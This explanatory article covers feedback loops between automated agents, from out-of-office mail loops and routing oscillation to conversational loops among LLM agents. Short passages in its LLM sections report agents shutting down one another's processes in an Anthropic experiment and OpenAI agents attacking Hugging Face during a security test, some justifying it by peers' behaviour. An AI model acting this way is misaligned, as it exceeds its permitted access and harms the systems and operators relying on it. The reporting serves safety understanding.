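# Feedback loops between automated agents, from mail loops to LLM agents

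## What a feedback loop between automated agents is

A feedback loop between automated agents occurs when one program's output triggers a second program, whose output triggers the first one again. For example, if two people on holiday have both set up automatic email replies, each reply can trigger another. Email administrators have dealt with such loops for decades. They also occur among trading programs, among the bots that edit Wikipedia, and among agents built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

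Ana and Ben work for different companies. Before she leaves for two weeks, Ana sets her mail program to answer every incoming message with a short notice that she is away. Ben goes on leave the same evening. Before he goes, he emails Ana about an invoice, then switches on his own notice with the same setting.

Ben's question is the first message. Ana's program replies with the second, a notice that she is away, just as she wanted. Ben's program is set to answer every message, so it answers the notice with the third message, a notice that Ben is away too. Ana's program answers with the fourth, a copy of the second, and the fifth will be a copy of the third. If each notice takes 30 seconds to go out and arrive, the two mailboxes exchange 2,880 notices a day, and Ana and Ben come back to about 40,000.

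Both programs are working as configured. Ana and Ben each asked for an answer to every message, and neither considered that the sender might also be a program. Each notice causes exactly one more, so the traffic neither grows nor dies away. Engineers call the number of new notices each notice causes the loop gain, which here is one. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the internet standards document numbered RFC 3834, rules out the setting that Ana and Ben chose.

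Two servers can enter a feedback loop if each replies with an error message whenever it receives something it cannot interpret. One stray message in an unknown format is enough to start the loop. The first server returns an error, the second cannot interpret that error and returns its own, which the first cannot interpret either, and the exchange continues.

### The terms

An automated agent is a program that acts on events without a person approving each action. It may follow fixed rules, as Ana's mail program does, or use a language model. The word "agent" now usually suggests the second kind, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also counts rule-based automation as a form of AI agent. Its analysis covers only agents that use a language model.

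A trigger is an event that makes an agent act, such as a message, a changed file or a timer running out. A responder is an automated agent whose trigger is an incoming message and whose action is a reply. Moore adds that a responder works under "some well-defined set of conditions". The conditions matter because a responder that replies to every message also fits this definition.

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control engineering textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when something breaks the cycle. With only Ana on leave, the loop is open because Ben reads her notice and does nothing. Once Ben switches on his own notice, the loop closes, although nobody has changed Ana's program. Thermostats and cruise control depend on feedback,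 but it can also make a system unstable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists "destabilising dynamics" among the risks of AI agents that adapt to one another.

Agents can form a loop without sending each other anything. Reid and colleagues call any channel through which one agent affects another a "link", and their examples include a file system that several agents read and write. Most LLM agents inside companies currently interact this way, if they interact at all. Few of the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents, but agents working for different employees could interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Nobody designs a loop of that kind, and the owner of one agent may not know that the other exists.

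### One program repeating itself

An infinite loop, a much older programming problem with a similar name, is a set of instructions that one program repeats forever because the condition for leaving never comes true. This can happen, for instance, when the program resets its loop counter on every pass. The fault is in that program's code, where a careful reader can usually find it.

The loop exists only while Ana's and Ben's mail programs are both running and can reach each other. Each program sends one reply to each message it receives and then stops, and Ana's does this correctly 20,000 times. Reading or testing either program alone will therefore not reveal the loop, but switching off either one will end it.

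The distinction matters for reading the evidence on LLM agents because people use "loop" for both problems. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches source code for repeated model calls with no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 published agent projects and confirmed 68 faults in 47 of them. Only 14 of the faults were conversations among several agents with no cap on their length. There were also 17 retries, in which a program asks the model again each time it cannot use the answer, and 16 repeated tool requests by a model. So most of what they found was closer to one program repeating itself. The faults are places in the code where a runaway could happen, not runaways that were observed. And since the tool examines one project at a time, it would miss a loop between programs with different owners, like Ana's and Ben's.

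Both problems can occur in the same agents. Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave LLM agents access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. The agents were prone to circular conversations that used up resources, a form of feedback between agents. They also readily answered harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending, though these processes don't involve feedback between agents.

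### Three kinds of loop

In a reply loop, each message triggers another message, as with Ana and Ben. Nothing changes in the world except the number of messages.

In a correction loop, agents keep changing a shared object back to the state each is instructed to maintain. For example, two Wikipedia bots whose operators gave them different rules for the same link will each undo the other's edit whenever they find it. The agents may act minutes or months apart, and they don't need a way to contact each other because they interact through the page.

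In an escalation loop, each agent responds to the other with a larger or stronger action. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which agents told to rewrite the same software in different programming languages ended up shutting down one another's processes.

The boundaries between these types of loop are not sharp. Two agents that overwrite each other's version of a file are in a correction loop. If one then locks the file, and the other removes the lock and revokes the first agent's access, they are in an escalation loop. The difference still matters in practice, because a correction loop can run for years at the same low level while an escalation loop gets worse with each round.

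Many of these loops end up in livelock, a state in which every part keeps working but the whole makes no progress. The term comes from concurrent programming, where several threads (strands of one program) run at once. Oracle illustrates it in its Java tutorials with two people who meet in a corridor. Alphonse steps to his left to let Gaston pass, while Gaston steps to his right to let Alphonse pass. They are still face to face, so both step back the other way. Livelocked threads are still running but are, in Oracle's words, "too busy responding to each other to resume work". In deadlock, which is better known, the threads are blocked because each is waiting for another.

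That makes livelock awkward to detect, because a monitor that checks whether a program is running and producing output will find that it is. Loop & Retry's *Multi-agent livelock* (2026), a post on a software blog with no named author, describes livelock between an LLM agent and another that reviews its work. The reviewer flags a problem, the fix fails a different check, and the pair keep spending money while every step looks correct. The post distinguishes oscillation, escalation and "polite deferral", in which the agents keep handing the task back to each other. These match the correction, escalation and reply loops fairly well, but this is a practitioner's classification and isn't evidence of how often any of the three occurs.

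### What an LLM agent is

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. It processes text as tokens, each about the length of a short word, and providers bill for its use by the token. The model cannot open a file or send an email on its own, and it runs only when other software calls it.

An LLM agent is a model together with the software that keeps calling it. Reid and colleagues call that software the harness. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are actions the harness can carry out, such as running a command, searching the web or sending a message. If the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Otherwise, the harness treats the output as the final answer and stops.

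Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent software, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing software tests. On the first call, the model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. On the second, it requests the contents of two files. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all the tests pass. On the fourth, it reports that the bug is fixed and requests no tool, so the run ends.

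Each of those four steps is a turn, meaning one model call that ends in a message or an action. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents a similar product, defines a turn in nearly the same way, as one model call and its consequences. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, instead uses "turn" for everything from the user's request to the final answer, which may include hundreds of model calls. A limit of "20 turns" can therefore allow far more model calls in one product than in another.

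The model retains nothing between calls. It appears to remember because the harness resends the full conversation history, including messages, tool requests and results, on every turn. This makes long conversations expensive. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the *n*th call carries 1,000 × *n* tokens, and *n* turns carry 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. Ten turns therefore carry 55,000 tokens, and a hundred carry just over five million, about 92 times as many. Bolin confirms that the amount of text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, although the provider can avoid most of the repeated computation by storing its work on the part that has not changed.

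Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. This limit does not stop a runaway conversation in OpenAI's agent, because the harness replaces a long history with something shorter and continues.

So an LLM agent already contains a loop even when it runs alone, and in normal use the model's own output ends that loop. Anthropic's software sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one. Connecting two such agents creates a second loop around the first. When one agent finishes its task, it sends a message and its run ends as it should, but the message starts a run of the other agent. Replacing Ana's mail program with the most capable model available would leave the structure the same, though each reply might now involve dozens of turns and real actions.

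### What the loops cost

The most obvious losses are money and computing capacity. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of their 68 faults could run up charges for model use, and that the same number could tie up the model service and make other requests wait. Five could exhaust the quota of calls that an outside service allows, which would also stop anything else that relies on that quota. Similarly, an email loop can fill a mailbox, which then rejects mail from people outside the loop.

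Damage to shared work is harder to quantify. An agent that repeats an action with outside effects may create duplicate records or support tickets, which someone then has to clean up. Reid and colleagues describe a less visible form, in which one agent's false output enters a shared file, other agents treat it as fact and build on it, and people then rely on the result.

All of this gets worse the longer nobody checks, and people give jobs to automated agents largely so that they don't have to check. Ana and Ben turned on their notices because they would not be reading their mail, so neither sees the 40,000 messages. With LLM agents, a failure can also spread through a group faster than a person can step in. Someone who eventually reads the logs may find no step that was wrong. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation", meaning that the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable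 on their own.

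## Why correct parts can make a runaway whole

Ana's and Ben's mail programs have a loop gain of exactly one. Most combinations of automated agents have a higher or lower gain, and that gain depends on the combination rather than on any single agent.

### Loop gain

The loop gain, *R*, is the average number of messages that each message causes in the next round. A single message, the seed, therefore causes an average of *R* messages in the first round, *R*² in the second, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average total, including the seed, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*). If Ana's and Ben's programs each answered a random half of the messages they received, *R* would be 0.5 and the average total would be two messages. At 0.9 the total would be 10, and at 0.99 it would be 100.

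Individual seeds vary widely around these averages. Suppose the number of replies to each message varies at random around *R* = 0.99, following a Poisson distribution. More than a third of seeds then get no reply, and more than half produce three messages or fewer, but about one in sixty sets off more than a thousand. Someone who tries such a system a dozen times will probably see no chain that long and conclude that the system is safe.

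An exchange never ends if every message gets exactly one reply. If the number of replies varies randomly but averages one, every exchange eventually reaches a round with no replies and stops, although the average total number of messages is infinite. Ana's and Ben's programs always send one reply per message, so chance will not end their loop.

When each message triggers more than one reply on average, traffic grows exponentially. Suppose five colleagues share an email thread, all five are away, and each one's program replies to all. A message from one of them reaches the other four programs, and each sends a reply. Each reply reaches four programs again, so the second round has 16 messages and round *k* has 4^*k*. Round ten has 1,048,576. Moore uses the programmers' name for this pattern, "sorcerer's apprentice mode".

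No real system grows forever. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) models the spread of claims among LLM agents with the same arithmetic, in which cascades stay small below one, grow rapidly above it and vary greatly in size close to it. In that model, the number of agents, the context window and the depth of the task all cap the growth. A cap doesn't necessarily end the loop, though. A mail server at full capacity can keep delivering notices at that rate.

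When all the agents behave alike, the number of messages each one sends per message received is enough to predict whether the exchange will run away. If they differ, their numbers have to be multiplied together around the loop. Suppose one agent sends three messages for each one it receives. If it is paired with an agent that answers one message in ten, each trip around the loop multiplies the traffic by 0.3, and the exchange dies out. If the same agent is paired with one that answers half its messages, the factor is 1.5 and the exchange runs away.

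For larger groups, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a matrix **P** whose entries measure how much one agent's false statements add to another's. If **H** lists the amount of falsehood in each agent's output, the amounts in the next round are **P** × **H** plus any new errors. The effects of an error fade if the matrix's spectral radius, roughly the factor by which it multiplies activity per round in the long run, is below 1. The corresponding figure for the five reply-all programs is 4. The model is simplified in that it keeps the influences fixed, whereas real agents may respond differently as a conversation goes on.

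### Delay

Loop gain is measured per round, so how fast traffic grows also depends on how long a round takes. If each round takes a time *d*, traffic grows by a factor of *R*^(*t*/*d*) after time *t*. At *R* = 2, traffic reaches a million messages per round after twenty rounds, which takes almost three weeks at one round a day but twenty seconds at one round a second. At the daily rate, someone who checks every morning will find four messages on the second day. The five colleagues' programs, at 30 seconds a round, reach a million messages per round in five minutes.

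At a gain of one, delay affects only how fast the loop runs. Two servers that answer each other in a hundredth of a second exchange 8.64 million messages a day, while Ana and Ben exchange 2,880. Slowing the replies limits the damage and gives people time to notice, but doesn't stop the loop. It can also make the loop harder to recognise, since two changes made three weeks apart don't look connected.

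### The token cost of a long exchange

LLM agents are often slow, because one reply may take minutes. Their loops can still be expensive, because the harness resends the whole history on every turn. If two agents exchange messages of *m* tokens each, the agent replying on turn *k* reads *m*(*k* − 1) tokens, and together they read *m* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns. With 300-token messages and 100 turns, the two agents read 1,485,000 tokens to write 30,000. Instructions, tool descriptions and tool results add to the tokens read.

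At a gain of one, the number of messages per hour stays flat while the hourly cost rises, so a monitor that counts messages will show nothing unusual.

Providers use caching to avoid repeating computation, which makes rereading old text cheaper. If a reread token cost a tenth as much as a new one, the bill for old text would fall by 90%, but doubling the length of a long conversation would still roughly quadruple that part of the bill.

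A limit on the history has a larger effect in the long run. Suppose the harness keeps only the latest 50 messages, or 15,000 tokens. Once the conversation is longer than that, the agents read the same number of tokens each turn, so the total grows linearly. Over a thousand turns, they would read about 14.6 million tokens instead of 150 million. But the limit may also remove the message in which one agent reported that the task was finished. Reid and colleagues note that even within the window, agents in long interactions can lose important context and drift from their task.

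### When no state satisfies every agent

Some loops persist because no state meets every agent's condition for stopping. Suppose two scripts monitor the currency field in a shared price list. Whenever the field changes, one script sets it to euros if it isn't already, and the other does the same with dollars. Either script alone would make at most one change, but together they overwrite each other indefinitely because the field can't hold both values at once.

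A group of agents can settle only in a state that every agent leaves alone. If one heating controller accepts 18 to 22 degrees and another accepts 21 to 25, both can rest at 21.5. If the first accepts only 20 degrees and the second only 23, they can't both rest, because any temperature will cause at least one of them to act.

With three or more agents, the conflict can be much harder to see. The internet consists of independently run networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which routes they can offer. Each network's operators rank the routes on offer by their own criteria, such as price. In *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) proved that such rankings can leave the networks with no stable set of routes. In their example, called "bad gadget", the routers change routes forever.

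Three networks in a ring are enough to show the mechanism. Each has a direct link to the same destination, but its operators would rather send traffic through the next network in the ring (1 through 2, 2 through 3, and 3 through 1), provided that network is using its own direct link. The operators don't allow any longer route.

| Change | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | direct | direct |
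| 1 takes its preferred route | via 2 | direct | direct |
| 2 takes its preferred route, which breaks 1's | via 2 (broken) | via 3 | direct |
| 1 falls back | direct | via 3 | direct |
| 3 takes its preferred route, which breaks 2's | direct | via 3 (broken) | via 1 |
| 2 falls back | direct | direct | via 1 |
| 1 takes its preferred route, which breaks 3's | via 2 | direct | via 1 (broken) |
| 3 falls back | via 2 | direct | direct |

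The last row is the same as the second, so the cycle repeats. Changing the order of moves would not help. In a settled state, each network would use its direct link exactly when the next one did not, so direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring. That is impossible with three networks, but Griffin and colleagues show that a pair with such preferences has two stable solutions.

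They trace the problem to a "dispute wheel", a circle of rankings that cannot all be satisfied at once. Without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable solution and the routers always reach it. If there is one, the outcome can depend on timing. Their "naughty gadget" has a stable solution but can oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before reaching it. Another example is stable until a single link fails, which turns it into bad gadget.

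Collecting everyone's rankings and checking them in advance may not be practical either. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable solution exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Their results show that conflicting policies could cause instability on the internet, but they wrote that it was not known whether such policies had caused any of the instability engineers had observed.

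### Why the whole need not terminate

Every agent in these examples finishes its work. Each currency script writes one value and exits, and each router picks a route and stops. A proof that a program terminates covers one run on one input. It doesn't limit the number of runs, and in a loop each run supplies the input for the next.

Programmers usually prove termination by finding a quantity that falls with every step and can't fall forever. For Ana's program, that quantity can be the number of unanswered messages in her inbox, and for Ben's, the number in his. But each reply that lowers Ana's count by one raises Ben's by one, so the sum never falls. To prove that the pair stops, an engineer needs a quantity that every action by either program lowers, such as the number of replies left in a fixed allowance for the whole conversation. Neither program has such a quantity, and neither needs one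 when it runs alone.

### Telephone features

Telephone companies had this problem long before LLM agents. Starting in the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let them add optional features such as call forwarding and voicemail. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) uses "feature interaction" for any case in which one feature changes the effect of another.

One of her examples is a forwarding loop. Alice signs up for a mobility service, so the phone company forwards her office number to the service, which sends each call on to wherever she is. When her schedule shows she is in the office, the service sends the call to her office number, which forwards it back to the service.

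Another example is a livelock. A feature named Call ASAP waits until both phones are free, rings the subscriber, then rings the other person and connects the two. If any step fails, it sets a short timer and tries again. Alice and Bob both switch it on to reach each other while Alice is on another call. When she hangs up, both copies start at about the same time. Alice's copy rings Alice and Bob's copy rings Bob, so neither can reach the second phone, and both give up. The two timers run out together and the same thing happens again. Both phones are free between attempts, and either copy alone would have connected the call.

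Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) point out in *Feature interaction*, their review of the field, that developers usually build and test features in isolation. They conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing can cope with the number of combinations. A system with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Some conflicts appear only when different people subscribe to different features. For example, if a customer blocks her phone from calling a certain number and then calls a friend who forwards his calls to that number, either the block or the forwarding fails.

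Even someone who finds an interaction may not know whether it is a fault. Zave describes a case in which Alice forwards her calls to Bob, who forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk today, Alice's calls should reach Carol. If Alice has borrowed Bob's office while he is on holiday, and Carol is Bob's secretary, Alice's calls should not reach Carol. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases, and only the people's reasons for them differ.

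### Where the fault lies

Accident research provides the strongest support for the claim that no part is at fault. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had instructions to make it leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it responded as programmed. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

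Every component worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have helped. Leveson distinguishes reliability, the probability that a part meets its specification, from safety, which is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Loop gain is also a property of the whole system.

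The sociologist Charles Perrow's better-known theory of "normal accidents" makes a slightly weaker claim. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw when a system's parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning there is little slack or delay between them. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 involved four failures that the operators could easily have handled individually. In the purest cases, according to the entry, "no one did anything seriously wrong".

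Perrow's accidents still begin with something breaking, whereas nothing breaks in Ana and Ben's exchange. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes this gap and adds that working components can also interact unsafely. Perrow's category is also narrow. *Accidents, Normal* does not count the Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger disasters as true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. So anyone who says that a runaway had no faulty part has to show it case by case.

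Moore takes the opposite view of mail programs. His standard rules out the setting Ana and Ben chose and defines sorcerer's apprentice mode as a bug, so by that measure both programs are defective.

Both views of the program are right because they rest on different specifications. If the specification is "answer every message with this notice", Ana's program is correct all 20,000 times. If it is "let people who write to me know that I am away", the program goes wrong with its first reply to Ben's notice, because no person wrote that notice. If it is "never take part in a mail loop", the program is defective even before it receives a message. The second specification excludes replies to other automata by implication, and only the third addresses them directly.

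The reactor's software was likewise correct only in that it followed its instruction, which ignored what the rest of the plant might be doing. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, such as wrong assumptions about the system that the software controls. On this account, the fault is in the requirements, so testing the program against them will never reveal it.

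It seems reasonable, then, to require every specification to mention other automata, and this works well for mail. A mail responder can follow a simple rule without knowing who is at the other end, and the rule puts almost no burden on its owner. The requirement works less well for the currency scripts because their two owners gave incompatible orders, a conflict that a guard in the code can't resolve. If either script stopped after three attempts, the loop would end, but the field would hold whichever value came last.

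Identifying a defective part is even harder in routing. Griffin and colleagues show that routers always settle if every network prefers the route that crosses the fewest networks. Other rankings aren't necessarily defective, since their "good gadget" contains networks that prefer longer routes and still settles. A rule strict enough to prevent every conflict would forbid many harmless preferences, including ones that operators have commercial reasons to hold. In the ring of three, changing any one network's ranking would end the cycle, but nothing in the rankings indicates which network should change its ranking.

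Investigators may still name a single cause for such a case, but Leveson argues that their choice mostly reflects where they stopped looking. After an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, investigators could attribute the captain's selection of the wrong radio beacon to pilot error, charts that didn't match the flight computer, poor training or the lack of an international standard, among other things. Each explanation was logically complete. Investigators looking for someone to blame tend to stop at a suitable candidate, who in an endless mail exchange might be Ana, Ben or the company that wrote the software.

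Runaway loops are not inevitable. Perrow concluded that the most dangerous of the complex, tightly coupled systems he studied should not exist. Dulac and colleagues call this too pessimistic, because the only safety measure he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen the connections between its parts, and loosening one connection in a loop is enough to stop it from running away.

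### The same argument about LLM agents

Recent reports on LLM agents mostly take the system view. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They list conversational loops among the failures to expect even when one organisation controls every agent. Their 2026 report concludes that an organisation has to govern the system of interacting agents, because some failures cannot be divided up among the individual agents. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, likewise argues that, where safety is concerned, a group can lack a property that all its members have, or have a dangerous one that none of them has.

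An experiment on herding gives this view some direct support. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of LLM agents recommend unfamiliar songs. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, and others could not. Those that could produced runaway cascades, in which the group's favourites became extreme, unpredictable and increasingly unrelated to the songs' own appeal. This happened even though taking other listeners' choices as a hint is sensible for one agent. The LLM groups were generally far more prone to these cascades than people were, and less able to correct themselves. The cascades were in opinion rather than message traffic, so the result doesn't show that such agents would message one another without end.

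Many of the failures that Reid and colleagues examine, however, start with an ordinary mistake by one agent, which the others pass on. In a study by Barrak that they cite, a chain of three agents planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of the errors that reached them. A more reliable planner would have helped there, whereas more reliable parts would not have helped at the chemical reactor.

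The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is also a poor example of correct parts going wrong together. OpenAI's agents attacked it in 2026 during a security test, and some justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing the same. But Anderson points out that agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group seems to have made existing misbehaviour worse.

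An LLM agent's specification is largely a set of written instructions, and Reid and colleagues warn that these can't fully determine what the agent does when it runs. Gaps in the instructions matter too. A company may build an agent to deal with customers and regard it as a system under its own control, but that is true only while the customers are people. When a customer sends an agent instead, the company's agent is connected to a program that the company doesn't control and that the instructions may not mention, much as Ana's was when Ben went on leave.

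## Mail loops and the rules that stop them

An email program usually cannot detect whether a person or another program sent the message it is about to answer. Ana and Ben's loop depends on this, as do several others that mail administrators have been trying to prevent since at least the 1990s. The rules they settled on are simple, but many work only if the program at the other end also follows them.

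### How the loops run

Two responders that answer each other send mail at a constant rate. A mailing list can make the loop much worse because it copies every message it receives to all its members. Suppose Ana belongs to a list of 500 people on which replies go to the whole list. Someone posts a question, Ana's responder answers it, the list sends her notice to all 500 members, and her responder answers its own notice. Each round still produces only one notice, but it reaches 500 mailboxes. If three members are away, every notice reaches three responders and causes three more. Round ten then has 59,049 notices, which the list turns into about 30 million deliveries.

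Williams (2001), in *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders*, described a loop of this kind on a list he had just started. One member's vacation program caused 5,000 messages to go to the list before anyone caught it. Williams removed the member, but the member's mail server then seemed to start a second loop with the address that handles requests about the list.

Mailing lists can also loop without a responder. Crocker (2022), in *Delivered-To Header Field*, gives the example of two lists that are members of each other. A message sent to either list circulates between them indefinitely, and the members of both get another copy on each cycle.

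Bounces, the notices a mail server sends back when it cannot deliver a message, cause a third kind of loop. Microsoft's *The Effects of Message Looping* describes a Unix computer that emails automatic status reports to an employee. After the employee leaves, the company's Microsoft Exchange server bounces the next report to the Unix computer's administrator address, which forwards all its mail to the same former employee. The server then bounces the forwarded message, and the cycle repeats.

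Each bounce encloses the previous one, so the message grows. Exchange allows 250 layers of enclosure by default, which bring the message to about 3 megabytes. It bounces any message that exceeds this limit, so the loop continues. Each loop runs at a constant rate, but every new status report starts another. At one report every 15 minutes, 96 loops are running after a day, and the server is continually processing about 300 megabytes of mail.

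A single message can also start a loop that lasts for days. In Boston Linux & Unix's *Mail loop advice?* (2013), a user asked for help after a friend sent him an email with a very large attachment. His provider bounced it, the friend's provider bounced the bounce, and a week later the two providers were still flooding the friend's account with messages.

Circular forwarding can multiply messages much faster. Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, imagines a user with three accounts who wants mail to any of them to reach all three. The user sets each account to forward to the other two, so every copy that arrives becomes two, and each of those becomes two more. If the servers reject a message after 50 hops from one server to the next, 2^50 copies reach the limit, and the original sender gets about 1.1 quadrillion bounces. With only two accounts forwarding to each other, a single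 copy would go back and forth and produce one bounce at the end.

Help desk software adds a complication because it creates a record for each email. *Autoresponders* (Herrick, 2008) describes how Herrick closed a request, or "ticket", in his company's system and had the system notify several users. One of them was away, and her automatic out-of-office reply caused the system to open a new ticket containing it.

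If the system also acknowledges each new ticket by email, it completes the loop. Oracle's *Looping Email AutoResponder* (2019), a customer forum post, describes a company that had this problem with a customer whose system acknowledged every email. Each acknowledgement triggered another from the other system, and each of the customer's messages opened a new case. The messages arrive at a constant rate, but staff have to clear up the cases afterwards.

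The bug report *autoresponders cause mail loops*, which dobey posted on the fault-tracking site Launchpad, describes a similar loop in which the notices become comments on a software fault. The loop runs until someone unsubscribes the absent user or the user comes back. Such sites usually email each new comment to everyone who follows the fault, so several absent followers could multiply the traffic, as on a mailing list.

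### Sorcerer's apprentice mode

Moore defines "sorcerer's apprentice mode" as a bug in which a program responds to one message by sending several, each of which triggers the same bug when it arrives. The name comes from a story in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot make it stop, and chops it in two, after which both halves fetch water. Bernstein's three accounts fit Moore's definition, but Ana and Ben's exchange doesn't.

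Network engineers also gave the name to a fault in the Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP), a simple way to copy files between computers. The University of Bath, for example, used it to install start-up software on its library computers. A TFTP server sends a file as numbered packets and waits for the client to acknowledge each one before sending the next. If a packet or an acknowledgement seems to be lost, the side waiting for it resends its own last message.

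University of Bath's *Notes on "TCP/IP Illustrated* traces what happens when the network merely delays a packet, say number 10:

1. The client gets tired of waiting, in effect, when its timer runs out, and it acknowledges packet 9 again.
2. Packet 10 arrives late, and the client acknowledges it.
3. The server receives the repeated acknowledgement of 9 and sends packet 10 again.
4. The server receives the acknowledgement of 10 and sends packet 11.

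The client receives a second copy of packet 10 and acknowledges it too, so the server sends packet 11 a second time. The client acknowledges both copies of packet 11, so the server sends packet 12 twice, and the one delay doubles all the traffic for the rest of the file.

This is milder than the bug Moore defines. Each extra packet causes one extra acknowledgement, which causes one extra packet, so the traffic doubles once and then stays level until the file ends. According to the internet standard reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome*, the extra packets may cause the transfer to time out, but if it completes, the file still arrives intact.

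The remedy is for the server not to resend a packet when it receives a duplicate acknowledgement. This breaks the loop, and either side can still resend after a timeout if a packet is lost. The standard made a fix mandatory, and Sollins (1992), in *TFTP Revision 2*, credits Noel Chiappa with revising the protocol to remove the bug. Nearly two decades later, Garrod (2011), in *potential TFTP bug*, found it in the then-current version of curl, a widely used file-transfer program.

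### Mail storms

A mail storm is a burst of email large enough to slow or stop a mail system. People caused most of the traffic in the best-known storms by pressing "reply all", so those storms are weak evidence about loops between programs.

*I survived Bedlam3* (Bliss, 2013) reports that on 14 October 1997 a Microsoft employee noticed that they were on an unfamiliar mailing list called Bedlam DL3 and wrote to the whole list asking to be removed. Many others replied to everyone with "Me too!", and some replied to everyone to ask people to stop replying to everyone.

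The usual figure for the storm is about 15.5 million messages in an hour, which the engineer Larry Osterman estimated in Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004). He assumed that 1,000 of the list's 13,000 members replied, which makes 13 million messages, and that 200 of them had asked for automatic receipts, which adds 2.6 million. The receipts did not form a loop, because a receipt doesn't cause another receipt.

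A real loop inside one program did make things worse. The part of Exchange that passes mail between servers crashed on a message with more than 8,000 recipients, after sending the first 8,000 copies. When it restarted, the message was still waiting, so it sent the same 8,000 people another copy and crashed again. Recovery took about two days. Microsoft then limited the number of recipients per message.

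A larger storm hit England's National Health Service (NHS) on 14 November 2016. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017) reports that an IT consultant created a mailing list for what she thought were fewer than 20 people. A software configuration error added every account on the service, about 840,000, to the list. The system carried 500 million emails in 75 minutes, compared with three to five million on a normal day.

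Each message to that list became 840,000 emails, so about 600 messages are enough to account for the total. That is around one "reply all" for every 1,400 recipients. Nobody could see how large the list was, and the official report blamed neither the consultant nor the people who replied. It found that the supplier, Accenture, had not delivered a limit on how many emails a user could send at once, which the contract required.

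Automatic replies caused another storm at Microsoft in September 2006. Microsoft's *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006) describes a list whose 2,500 members had all been given permission by mistake to send mail in the list's name. Someone did so, realised the message was a mistake and tried to recall it. Each member's mail program then automatically reported to the sender whether the recall had worked. The sender was the list, so all 2,500 reports went to all 2,500 members, making 6.25 million emails. Mail backed up for several hours, but the servers kept running.

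The figure of 6.25 million counts only the automatic reports, not the messages people sent to the list speculating about who was testing the security of the mail servers. The reports did not form a loop, because the programs reported on the recall but not on one another's reports, and the traffic ended after one round. If the programs had also responded to each report, the next round would have had 2,500 times as many.

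The clearest case of programs triggering one another is less well documented. Slashdot's *Looping E-mails Beat The Net Down*, a news item from March 2002, describes a Singapore women's magazine that sent mail to a long list of addresses. Some belonged to mailing lists and others to services that automatically confirm receipt, so the confirmations could circulate. The item gives no message count, and its headline is not reliable evidence of how much damage occurred.

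### Marks and empty addresses

Moore's first defence is to mark automatic replies. A responder adds the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" to the header of every message it sends, and it doesn't answer any message whose Auto-Submitted line has a value other than "no". This stops one responder from replying to another's notice. In *Avoid Mickey Mouse Email Loops*, the help-desk company Dovetail Software describes adding both the marking and the check to its product, with a few lines of code for each.

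The rule stops a loop only if one program marks its notices and the other checks for marks. Suppose Ana's program does both and Ben's does neither. Ben's program answers Ana's notice despite the mark. Its reply has no mark, so Ana's program answers it as it would a message from a person, and the loop continues. The loop would end if Ben's program either checked for marks or marked its own notices.

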